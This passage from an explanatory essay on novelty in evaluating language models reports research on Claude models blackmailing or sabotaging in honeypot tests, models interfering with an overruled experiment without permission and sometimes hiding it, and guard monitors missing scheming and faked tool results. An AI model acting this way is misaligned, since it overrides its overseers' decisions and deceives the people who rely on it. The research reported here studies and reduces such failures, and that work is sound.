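### Falling back on the pretraining prior

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude harmless might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, training for other skills might have had a harmful side effect, or safety training might have left a gap where the model reverted to its pretraining prior. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. On this account, the model treats the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it with what an AI in such a story would be likely to do.

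In the honeypot about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the scene was called Claude than when it had a random name, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. The temptation was the same under every name, so the difference presumably comes from what the model had learned about Claude. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training brings out and refines one of the many characters a model has learned to simulate. If they are right, a scene can be new relative to safety training simply because it features a different character.

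Kutasov and colleagues also ran a reduced version of Anthropic's post-training, focused on alignment data, on a smaller model. The rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and levelled off early. If this training had encouraged blackmail, the rate should have risen.

The most direct evidence came from changing the prior. The experimenters further trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it ordinary chat training. It misbehaved significantly less on the honeypots than a model that had only the chat training, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail or similar temptations.

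A larger collection worked better, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. It combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Many of the stories in such mixtures were about events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. The experimenters wrote them to show characters setting boundaries and staying calm, but are unsure whether those qualities matter or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would work as well.

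### Examples with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried to fill a gap in safety training directly, by adding examples of the missing situation. They generated scenes that closely resembled the honeypots, collected Claude's responses and kept only those in which it did not misbehave. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these examples reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across the three honeypots only from 22% to 15%.

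They then generated new responses by adding an instruction before each scene, such as one telling the model to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, and they removed the instruction before training. In the new responses the model still resisted the temptation, but it reasoned more about why. In one earlier response, an AI that inspected fishing boats had listed its tasks and goals like a consultant, whereas in one of the new ones, an AI that had a chance to falsify performance data discussed its duties of honesty and looked for a proper channel for its complaint. Training on the new responses cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

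| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenes, temptation resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenes, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More scenes with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | About 3 million | 19% |

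In the advice data, a user describes an ethically unclear situation, in which breaking a norm or evading oversight would achieve a reasonable goal, and the model gives careful advice. The user has to make the decision, the model has no tools and nothing at stake, and the data contains no honeypots. Even so, training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on about 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test.

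Kutasov and colleagues call the advice data "much more out-of-distribution", meaning far from the evaluation, whereas the phrase usually means far from the training data. The advice data and the evaluation are also more alike than their different formats suggest, because in both somebody has a legitimate goal and an improper way to reach it. This shared pattern may be why what the model learned from the advice carried over.

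The last row of the table shows that the improvement came mostly from the quality of the answers, so distance from the test cannot be the whole explanation. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, close to its starting rate, even though the questions were just as far from the honeypots.

A smaller experiment suggests that part of the gap was a difference in format. The experimenters took chats in which users made harmful requests, left the requests unchanged, and added varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model did not need. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these chats improved behaviour on the honeypots somewhat faster than training on the plain chats alone. The model's good behaviour may have been partly tied to conversations without tools.

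### How training near a test spoils it

The honeypots were useful because they represented a much larger class of situations that nobody had written down. Suppose a model would misbehave in a hundred kinds of situation and a test covers one of them. Training that corrects all hundred will reduce misbehavior on the test to zero, but so will training on close copies of the test, which may correct only that one. After training on close copies, zero misbehavior on the test is about equally probable whether or not the model has improved elsewhere, so it is almost no evidence that the model behaves well in general.

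Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on the imitation honeypots. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training data. In the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, the model trained on advice did better on a broad automated audit than the models trained on imitation honeypots. The honeypots were also a more useful test of the model trained on advice, because it had to apply what it had learned to a different kind of situation to score well.

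A test covers few situations, even if developers have kept it out of training. According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in new scenarios. In one, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The project lead has overruled the agent, and the experiment will start that night.

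Claude Opus 4.5 interfered with the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20. Both told the team each time, so this is a milder failure than blackmail. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these numbers because they had adjusted the scenario while testing it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in particular. The results still show that a model can get a perfect score on one honeypot and frequently act without permission in another.

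### Other readings of the Claude results

Anthropic's public explanation went beyond what its experiments showed. The Next Web (2026) quoted the company's researchers as saying they believed the source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". There is fairly good evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining, but much weaker evidence that it came from stories about evil AIs rather than something else in the corpus.

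The honeypot also resembles other kinds of story. It introduces a threat, a secret and a deadline, and a reader familiar with plots would expect the secret to matter. The model's blackmail may have come from the many stories in which one human blackmails another, with the model in the role of the desperate employee. Training on stories about admirable AIs would reduce blackmail in that case too, so a reduction doesn't show whether the behaviour came from stories about AIs misbehaving or from stories about human blackmailers. A better test would add or remove text about AI misbehaviour and leave the rest of the corpus unchanged. Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about AI misalignment, and OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* follows up their work.

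Reinforcement learning for other skills could also have caused the blackmail. Training a model to complete difficult tasks might teach it to remove obstacles, including people who want to switch it off. Kutasov and colleagues reject this partly because behaviour kept improving during their reinforcement learning runs, but those runs used tasks chosen to make the model harmless. The runs are good evidence that harmlessness training did not cause the blackmail, but much weaker evidence about training in coding or other work.

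A more radical objection is that the model treated the scenario as fiction. If so, both the blackmail and its disappearance reflect how the model writes fiction, and may be weak evidence of what it would do with a real executive's emails. The improvement on the broader audit only partly answers this objection, because the audit also relies on simulated situations.

Other critics doubt that the corpus matters much after post-training. A commenter on the essay *the void* imagines a model with one good character and one bad one. In this simplified case, more discussion of AI risk in the corpus shifts the odds between them by a couple of bits, while post-training applies many orders of magnitude more pressure. A two-bit shift multiplies the odds by four, while a twenty-bit shift from post-training, for example, would multiply them by about a million.

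However, post-training may affect some contexts more than others. It might shift the odds by twenty bits in an ordinary chat but by only one in a scene with tools and an AI with an unfamiliar name. In that scene, the two bits from the corpus would matter more than post-training. So the commenter could be right about chats while Kutasov and colleagues are right about the honeypots.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that earlier documents can still matter after post-training. The researchers trained models on documents discussing a model spec, a written description of how a developer wants a model to behave, and then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the spec in the earlier documents. A related project, *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, tried the approach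 on Gemini 3 Flash and found that the later chat training was effective at instilling traits, including in situations unlike the training data. Both stages therefore seem able to shape behaviour in new settings.

### Models that have never read the modern web

All these experiments added text to a corpus that already contained most of the web. A more drastic approach is to train a model from scratch only on text written before an idea existed.

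In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date had entered the public domain in the United States.

Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but trained on web text. The twin does better on standard tests of knowledge. When they removed questions that would make no sense in 1930, the gap shrank by about half, and the two models did about equally well on basic language and number tasks. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from poor scanning. In a controlled comparison, models trained on the raw output of conventional scanning software learned 30%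 as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

Experimenters tested how far such a model can go beyond its corpus by asking it to write functions in the programming language Python. Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so the experimenters put a few example functions in the prompt and gave the model 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved a small share of the problems, far fewer than models trained on the web. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a slight change to one of the examples. The most impressive was a function to decode a cipher that shifts each letter by five places. The prompt contained the encoding function, and the model changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Although Python was new to the model, this change requires some grasp of how to reverse an operation, which people understood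 long before 1930.

A historical corpus is useful for this purpose only if it excludes later text. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern influence also entered through post-training. The developers took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, a smaller version produced listicles. The assistant was therefore trained both on text almost entirely from before 1931 and on data that AI models helped to shape in 2026.

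In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter about post-training, allowing an answer to contain only words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens dated between 1700 and 1913, nearly 98% of it from Harvard's library books.

They then asked several historical models about 1,744 events. The conversational version of talkie gave substantially correct information about 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For one version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. The figures for later events may understate leakage, because a model can fail to recall an event that is in its corpus. If each model recalled leaked events as often as events before its cutoff, about 1.7% of the later events would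 have leaked into talkie's corpus and about 3% into TypewriterLM's. The true shares could be higher, because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents and are harder to recall. Luo and colleagues traced one leak, about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a periodical that had begun before 1913. The catalogue gave the year of its first issue, so later volumes passed the filter.

The same researchers found an unusually clear case in which a text was closer to one model's training data and further from another's. They took a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a description of an everyday activity, and kept only questions on fairly timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of these in the prose of the 1800s, aiming to keep the difficulty the same. Accuracy fell from 66.2% to 54.0% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model, rose from 36.2%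 to 40.0% for TypewriterLM, and barely changed for talkie. If the rewriting had only made the questions harder or easier, the scores should have moved in the same direction.

### What a model from 1930 could know about games and machines

A clean corpus from before 1931 cannot contain the prisoner's dilemma, the trolley problem or Newcomb's problem. Mathematicians devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. The trolley problem, the question of whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five, began with a 1967 article by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In Newcomb's problem, published in 1969, a person chooses between boxes that a very reliable predictor has already filled based on its forecast of the choice.

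Training data can contain older versions of moral and strategic dilemmas even if it lacks their modern names and standard payoff tables. In 1740 David Hume described two farmers who each lose their harvest because neither trusts the other to return a favour. Nineteenth-century courts tried sailors who had killed one person to save the others in a lifeboat. A model could learn about the dilemmas from accounts like these.

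Stories about rebellious creations are older still. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, which is within the period both corpora cover. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and ends with artificial workers destroying humanity, was published in 1920 and appeared in English in 1923. It could be in talkie's corpus but should not be in TypewriterLM's. A honeypot about a threatened machine would therefore not be wholly new to either model, although neither corpus should contain anything about a computer that refuses to be switched off.

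As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of talkie-1930 in a game or a classic moral dilemma. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It adapted 12 questions from old opinion surveys, such as whether a married woman should take a job when her husband can support her. Talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, answered each by completing a sentence with a verdict and a reason, and 240 people each tried to predict one model's answers.

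The experiment measured changes in participants' views. Those who saw talkie's answers lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while those who saw GPT-5.5's answers lowered theirs only from 5.54 to 5.39. The experiment is limited evidence about talkie's moral judgement because Yakura and colleagues sampled many completions and chose one for each question, favouring the model's most common position but rejecting answers that were incoherent or hard to guess. The questions also concern customs that people argued about at length before 1931, so talkie's training data probably covered them well.

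Anyone who tests talkie in a game will have to work out whether poor play comes from the game being new to the model or from the model being weak. On *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, talkie's conversational version struggled even to fill gaps in a text, although it wrote period passages better than other open models. If it played the prisoner's dilemma badly, it might simply have failed to follow the rules. The modern twin would be a useful control, since it has the same size and architecture and was probably trained on text about the game. But the two models' training data also differ in every other way that old books differ from the web, so a difference in play would not show that training on game theory had caused it.

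### Restricting what a monitor has seen

Developers can also control the other body of data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies guard models, which read conversations and flag unsafe ones. Failures that are new to a commercial guard model are hard to find, because its developers have trained it on vast amounts of safety data that outsiders cannot inspect. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models and deliberately left certain failures out of the training data.

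Feng and colleagues' benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has a training set of about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and seven test sets that each contain a different failure missing from the training set. To check that these failures were missing, they had a language model search samples of the training data for the property that defined each test set. It usually reported matches in less than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives. They acknowledge that the failures are not new relative to the pretraining data of the models they used, but argue that this matters less because a guard model learns which behaviour is acceptable mainly from post-training.

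They set each guard model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind, and then counted the share of unsafe ones it caught. They also tried adding two measures of unfamiliarity to the guard's score. One was perplexity, which rises with a text's average surprise per token, and the other was the Mahalanobis distance of the model's activations from those for safe training conversations:

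S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

S_OOD measures unfamiliarity, and λ is its weight. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of the familiar failures, so that the seven test sets did not affect the choice. The results below are for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

| Unsafe conversations | Guard alone | With both measures |
|---|---|---|
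| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Pretending that a tool worked | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure computer code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven new failures | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The fall from 91% on familiar failures to an average of 31% on new ones suggests that pretraining on descriptions of a failure is not enough to make a guard model flag it. But failures absent from the training set vary widely, since the guard caught 83% of one and none of another. Some of the low scores may have a cause other than unfamiliarity. The training labels were about harmful intent in conversations and did not mark careless code as unsafe. The guard might have recognised the insecure code but classed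 it as safe under the definition it had learned. If so, the distribution shift changed both the inputs and the rule that connects them to right answers.

Feng and colleagues trained guards on six of the new failures and tested them on the seventh. This improved detection of scheming and hidden tool use well beyond the combined results of the guards trained on single failures, but the gain was small for most of the other failures.

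They also translated safe conversations into Swahili, which made them new to the detector but no more dangerous. The guard alone flagged none of them, but a guard that never flagged anything in Swahili would get the same result, and the benchmark has no unsafe Swahili conversations to rule that out. With Mahalanobis distance added, the system flagged 98.4% of them. After they added just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, the false alarm rate fell to 7.6%, while average detection across all eight sets of unsafe conversations, including the familiar failures, stayed at 44.8%.

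## New wording and new structure

A measure of wording can't tell whether a new prompt contains a new problem. Deciding that requires exact definitions of surface and structural novelty.

### Sharing a structure

We can describe a situation as a set of parts, such as people, actions and outcomes, together with a list of the features we care about. A feature can be a property of a single part, such as being a prisoner, or a relation, such as one outcome being better for somebody than another. Two situations share a structure, or are isomorphic, relative to that list if we can pair their parts one to one in a way that preserves every listed feature. For a relation R, this means that R(a, b) holds in one situation exactly when R(f(a), f(b)) holds in the other, where f(a) is the part paired with a. A solution that depends only on the listed features then carries over from one situation to the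 other.

A prompt has surface novelty when its wording, names, setting or format is new but the reference data contains an isomorphic situation, and structural novelty when the data contains no such situation. Both definitions also depend on the list of features. If the list includes people's names, two stories with different names never share a structure, and if the list is empty, any two situations with the same number of parts share one.

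The distinction comes from psychologists who wanted to explain analogy. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, separates attributes, which describe one object, from relations, which connect two or more. On Gentner's theory, people interpreting an analogy discard attributes and try to preserve relations. For example, people who hear that a hydrogen atom is like the solar system conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow.

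The sun is both heavier and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner attributes this to mass being part of a connected system in which attraction, distance and motion all depend on one another, while temperature plays no part. People prefer to map whole systems like this, which Gentner calls the systematicity principle. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) adds a formal statement of "parallel connectivity", which requires a mapping that pairs two relations to also pair the things they relate, in the same order. Gentner (2025) writes in *Analogy* that researchers now generally agree that analogy works by aligning relations.

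### The tumour and the fortress

People often fail to notice that two problems share a structure. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a puzzle in which a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants had first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that attacked along several roads at once.

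Pedone et al. (2001) summarise these experiments and later ones. About 10% of people found the solution without any story, and about 30% found it after reading about the general. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, roughly another 50% succeeded. So most of the people who failed without the hint could map rays onto soldiers but had not thought of the story.

A language model could fail on a disguised problem for the same reason. If it fails without a hint but succeeds with one, it could probably handle the structure, and the new wording kept it from using something it had learned. If it fails even with the hint, it may have trouble with the structure itself.

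### Two suspects and two bakeries

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story in which a prosecutor questions two suspects in separate rooms. Each can stay silent or testify against the other. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both testify, each serves three. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves five years.

Game theorists label the outcomes from one player's point of view. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting against a cooperator. R is the reward when both cooperate, P is the punishment when both defect, and S is what a lone cooperator gets. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Here, testifying shortens a suspect's sentence by one year if the other stays silent and by two if the other testifies.

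Changing only the wording turns the suspects into two bakeries on the same street, each choosing a high or a low price. If both choose high, each earns $400 a week, and if both choose low, each earns $200. If only one chooses low, it earns $500 and the other earns nothing. A high price corresponds to silence, a low price to testifying, and each year in prison to $100 of lost profit. This pairing preserves the order of the outcomes and the relative gaps between them, so advice for the suspects also applies to the bakers.

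The next variant swaps the top two payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. In this version, the prosecutor has no case without testimony, so two silent suspects both go free, while a suspect who testifies alone has to admit a part in the crime and serves a year. The other prison sentences stay the same. Now R > T > P > S, which makes the game a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each be tempted away by a hare.

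In the stag hunt, the best choice depends on trust. If the other suspect stays silent with probability p, the expected sentence is 5(1 − p) years for staying silent and p + 3(1 − p) years for testifying, so silence is better when p is above 2/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, silence adds 2 − p years to the expected sentence, so it is worse however much the suspects trust each other.

The final example changes both the wording and the structure by using a stag hunt between two bakeries. Suppose tourists visit the street only when both bakeries charge enough to afford good butter, in which case each earns $500. A bakery that cuts its price alone loses the tourists but takes all the local customers and earns $400, while its neighbour earns nothing. If both cut their prices, each earns $200.

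The table compares each version with the standard prison story and adds Gentner's name for that kind of comparison.

| | Prison story | Bakery story |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Old wording, old structure (literal similarity) | New wording, old structure (analogy) |
| Stag hunt | Old wording, new structure (mere appearance) | New wording, new structure (anomaly) |

"Anomaly" fits this case only loosely. Gentner's example is the claim that coffee is like the solar system, whereas the bakery stag hunt still has two players with two choices each, as in the standard story. "Old" and "new" are relative to a reader who has seen only the standard story. A language model may have been trained on all four combinations of wording and structure, because a web corpus contains many price wars and stag hunts.

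### When familiar wording misleads

The prison stag hunt may be harder than the bakery stag hunt, although less of it is new. Someone who recognises the two suspects may remember that testifying is the best choice and apply that answer to a game where it is wrong. The bakery version is less likely to remind the solver of a known answer, so the solver has to look at the payoffs. The altered river puzzle, in which the boat holds everything, can mislead solvers in the same way as the prison version.

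A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a solver recognises the prison story 60% of the time and then gives the remembered answer. The rest of the time it works the problem out, and is right 70% of the time. On the original game it is right in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% of cases. On the bakery stag hunt, where it recognises nothing, it is right in 70%. On the prison stag hunt it is right only when it fails to recognise the story and then reasons correctly, or 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the time. Accuracy on the bakery stag hunt could fall below that on the prison stag hunt if unfamiliar wording also made the problem much harder to work out.

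Familiar words can mislead even when the structure is old. In *Cross-Mapped Analogies*, Gentner and Toupin (1985) consider analogies in which surface similarity conflicts with shared relations. For example, we could rewrite the law in the prison story so that silence and testifying swap roles. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but silence in the old version now corresponds to testifying in the new one. A solver that matches the words instead will recommend the wrong action.

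Rewording a test to make it new may be the easier change for a model to handle. Keeping the wording and changing the structure is a better way to check whether the model is reciting an answer. But a model that fails such a test might still solve a problem that doesn't resemble a familiar one.

### Measuring new combinations

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers et al., 2020) introduced a measure for data made of known parts, called atoms, whose combinations are called compounds. Its dataset, CFQ, contains questions about films and people that a model must translate into database queries. Software generated the questions from a set of rules, so the researchers could track which rules (atoms) and which combinations of rules (compounds) produced each question (*-CFQ*, 2020).

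They wanted training and test sets with nearly the same atoms but very different compounds. To compare two sets, they used the Chernoff coefficient, which measures how much two distributions overlap:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

Here, pₖ is the share of item k in the training set and qₖ is its share in the test set. The coefficient is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no item in common. Divergence is one minus the coefficient:

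D_atom = 1 − C₀.₅(atoms in training ‖ atoms in test)

D_compound = 1 − C₀.₁(compounds in training ‖ compounds in test)

*Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) explains that, because α is smaller for compounds, whether a compound occurred in training at all matters more than how often it occurred. The paper applied the method to videos labelled with 97 kinds of verb and 300 kinds of noun, keeping atom divergence below 0.02 and compound divergence above 0.6.

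In the four games, for example, the atoms could be the two stories and the two payoff orders. Suppose the training set is half prison dilemmas and half bakery stag hunts, while the test set is half prison stag hunts and half bakery dilemmas. Each atom is equally common in both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. No pairing of story and payoff order appears in both sets, so the compound divergence is 1.

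Now move a tenth of the training set to the missing compounds, so that it contains 45% prison dilemmas, 45% bakery stag hunts, and 5% of each of the other two. The atom divergence is still 0. The coefficient for compounds is

2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 = 0.1^0.1 ≈ 0.79

and the compound divergence falls from 1 to 0.21. With α = 0.5 it would have fallen only to 0.68. In general, if the test compounds make up a share s of the training set, in the same proportions as in the test set, the divergence is 1 − s^0.1. Even when s is one in a million, that is 0.75 rather than 1. The measure therefore treats a handful of examples somewhere in a huge corpus as a real reduction in novelty, which seems reasonable if a model can learn from a few examples and too generous if it can't.

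Keysers et al. tested three neural network architectures and found a strong negative correlation between compound divergence and accuracy. Those networks are far smaller and older than today's language models, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models would do. But it shows that a measure of new combinations can predict errors without using the errors to define novelty.

Compound divergence alone doesn't separate new wording from new structure. In the example, a prisoner's dilemma in a bakery counts as a new compound, though only its story is new. To measure how new the structure is, we would have to leave out the stories and use atoms such as who moves when, who knows what and which outcomes each player prefers. CFQ does something similar by replacing the names of films and people with placeholders.

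### Centaur's held-out tests

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Its developers tested it on new wording and new structure separately. They built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, which describes 160 experiments in plain English and includes more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur reads a participant's session so far and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

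The score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Guessing at random scores 0.69 with two options and 1.10 with three. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with Llama before fine-tuning and with cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task.

They changed the cover story of the two-step task. In the Psych-101 version, people choose a spaceship, which takes them to one of two planets, and then choose an alien to ask for treasure. The new version involves magic carpets but is otherwise essentially the same.

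To change the structure, they used Maggie's farm, a task in which people pick apples from three sources and have to find out which source gives the biggest ones. Psychologists call this a three-armed bandit, after slot machines. Psych-101 includes several bandits with two options but none with three. For a new domain, they used questions based on the American law school admission test. They had kept all studies of logical reasoning out of Psych-101.

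| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Changed structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the tasks offer different numbers of options. Within each row, Centaur beat Llama, and its lead was at least as large with the changed structure as with the new cover story. The cognitive model generalized well to the magic carpets but did little better than guessing on Maggie's farm. The model's parameters came from the most similar experiment in Psych-101, which had two options.

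The change in structure was modest, however. Psych-101 also contains bandits with more than three options, as Binz and colleagues acknowledge, so a three-option bandit falls between cases that Centaur had trained on. The logical reasoning questions were new relative to Psych-101, but Llama's pretraining corpus probably included similar ones, since the web has many practice questions for admission tests.

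Other tests have been less favourable. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tried Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was also absent from its fine-tuning data. People sort cards by a rule that changes without warning and must work out the new rule from feedback. A model designed for the task predicted their choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur did the test itself, it followed outdated rules much more often than people do.

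In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and compared them with untuned models. All fourteen beat the best untuned model on familiar experiments, but only three did on 18 experiments from outside the collection. Size also mattered much more on the new experiments. Among eight closely comparable models, scores ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537 on familiar experiments but from 0.788 to 1.033 on new ones, where the larger models did better. Centaur is five times the size of the largest of these models, so it may transfer better. But a good score on familiar experiments is a poor guide to performance on new ones.

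### Removing the instructions

Centaur might also predict choices well without using the structure of the task. People often repeat their last choice or switch in regular ways, and a model could use these patterns in any experiment. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the prompt described no task. They attributed much of its advantage to patterns in each person's earlier choices.

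Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested three altered prompts on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. One left out the instructions but kept the record of what happened on each trial. Another replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. With either prompt, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. The most drastic prompt contained only the participant's earlier choices, and Centaur beat them on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

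The results don't quite establish that. Even without the instructions, a record such as "You press J and get 0 points" reveals most of the task's rules. Centaur also has to predict what a person did, and a record full of other answers is good evidence that the person was not following an instruction to press J. Centaur did best with the original prompts on all four tasks, so it was using at least some of the information that the altered prompts lacked.

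Oh and Gobet separated these sources of information in their own models, using 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained after each change:

retention = (ln k − altered score) / (ln k − original score)

where k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing. Retention is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than chance.

| Prompt | Retention |
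|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Details of each trial also masked | −0.12 |
| Only the history of choices left | −0.26 |

The masked prompts replaced numbers and objects with phrases such as "some points" or "a shape" but kept the form of the sentences. Masking those details lowered performance far more than removing the instructions did, so earlier choices and a familiar format cannot explain the models' success across these experiments.

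A model that had only lost the useful information could have guessed and scored 0, so the negative scores mean it was confidently wrong. Part of the loss may come from the strangeness of the masked prompts, since nothing in Psych-101 resembles a long record in which every reward is "some points".

Oh and Gobet's other experiment avoids this problem by changing only the order of trials. In one task, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and each set of objects is independent of the last. In another, people choose between money now and money later, and each offer depends on the previous answer. Shuffling the earlier trials barely affected the fine-tuned models' predictions in the first task but did affect them in the second. The models seem to have learned when order matters, which is part of a task's structure, although this comparison covers only two tasks.

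Centaur may not have needed its special training to handle the two-step task. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the task's structure without training them on it. These models matched human choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. A general model may need no special training for a task that can be described in a paragraph, as long as it is told the task's structure.

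### Old parts in new arrangements

Every game consists of players, choices, information and payoffs, all of which appear throughout any web corpus. One might therefore object that no structure is new to a language model, because every structure recombines parts the model has already learned.

This argument proves too much, because it also implies that no novel written in familiar words is new. Knowing the parts of a problem doesn't tell a solver what follows from their arrangement. The prison stag hunt has the same suspects, choices and four prison sentences as the prisoner's dilemma, and differs only in which outcome gets which sentence. That difference is enough to make trust matter, which it doesn't in the prisoner's dilemma.

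The objection is right that novelty comes in degrees. One way to grade it is by the size of the smallest combination of features missing from the reference data. Suppose games differ in three ways: the players can talk beforehand or not, they play once or repeatedly, and they move together or in turn. Of the eight possible kinds of game, four well-chosen examples cover every pair of features, such as talking with repeated play, or playing once with moves in turn. The other four kinds are still new, but only as combinations of three features. They are less new than a game with an unfamiliar pair, and much less new than one with a feature that never appeared in training.

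How well a model handles each degree is an empirical question. According to Lippl and Stachenfeld's *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (2025), it is still unclear under what conditions networks can handle new combinations of familiar components. Large language models often can, as with the falling fnurzle, but training a network to recombine parts doesn't guarantee success even slightly beyond its training data.

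Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, examined a network that other researchers had trained on many small artificial languages. Some words in these languages stand for coloured discs, and others for operations, such as repeating the previous disc three times. The network has to work out each language from a few examples. Training included operations that produced up to eight discs, so repeating a disc five times was within the training range, but repeating it nine times was not. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network struggled with rules only slightly different from those in training, and was inconsistent even on some problems of the familiar kind. The network was specialised, so its failures are weak evidence about large language models, but they do show that a problem made of familiar parts can still be hard for a model.

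### Who decides what counts as structure

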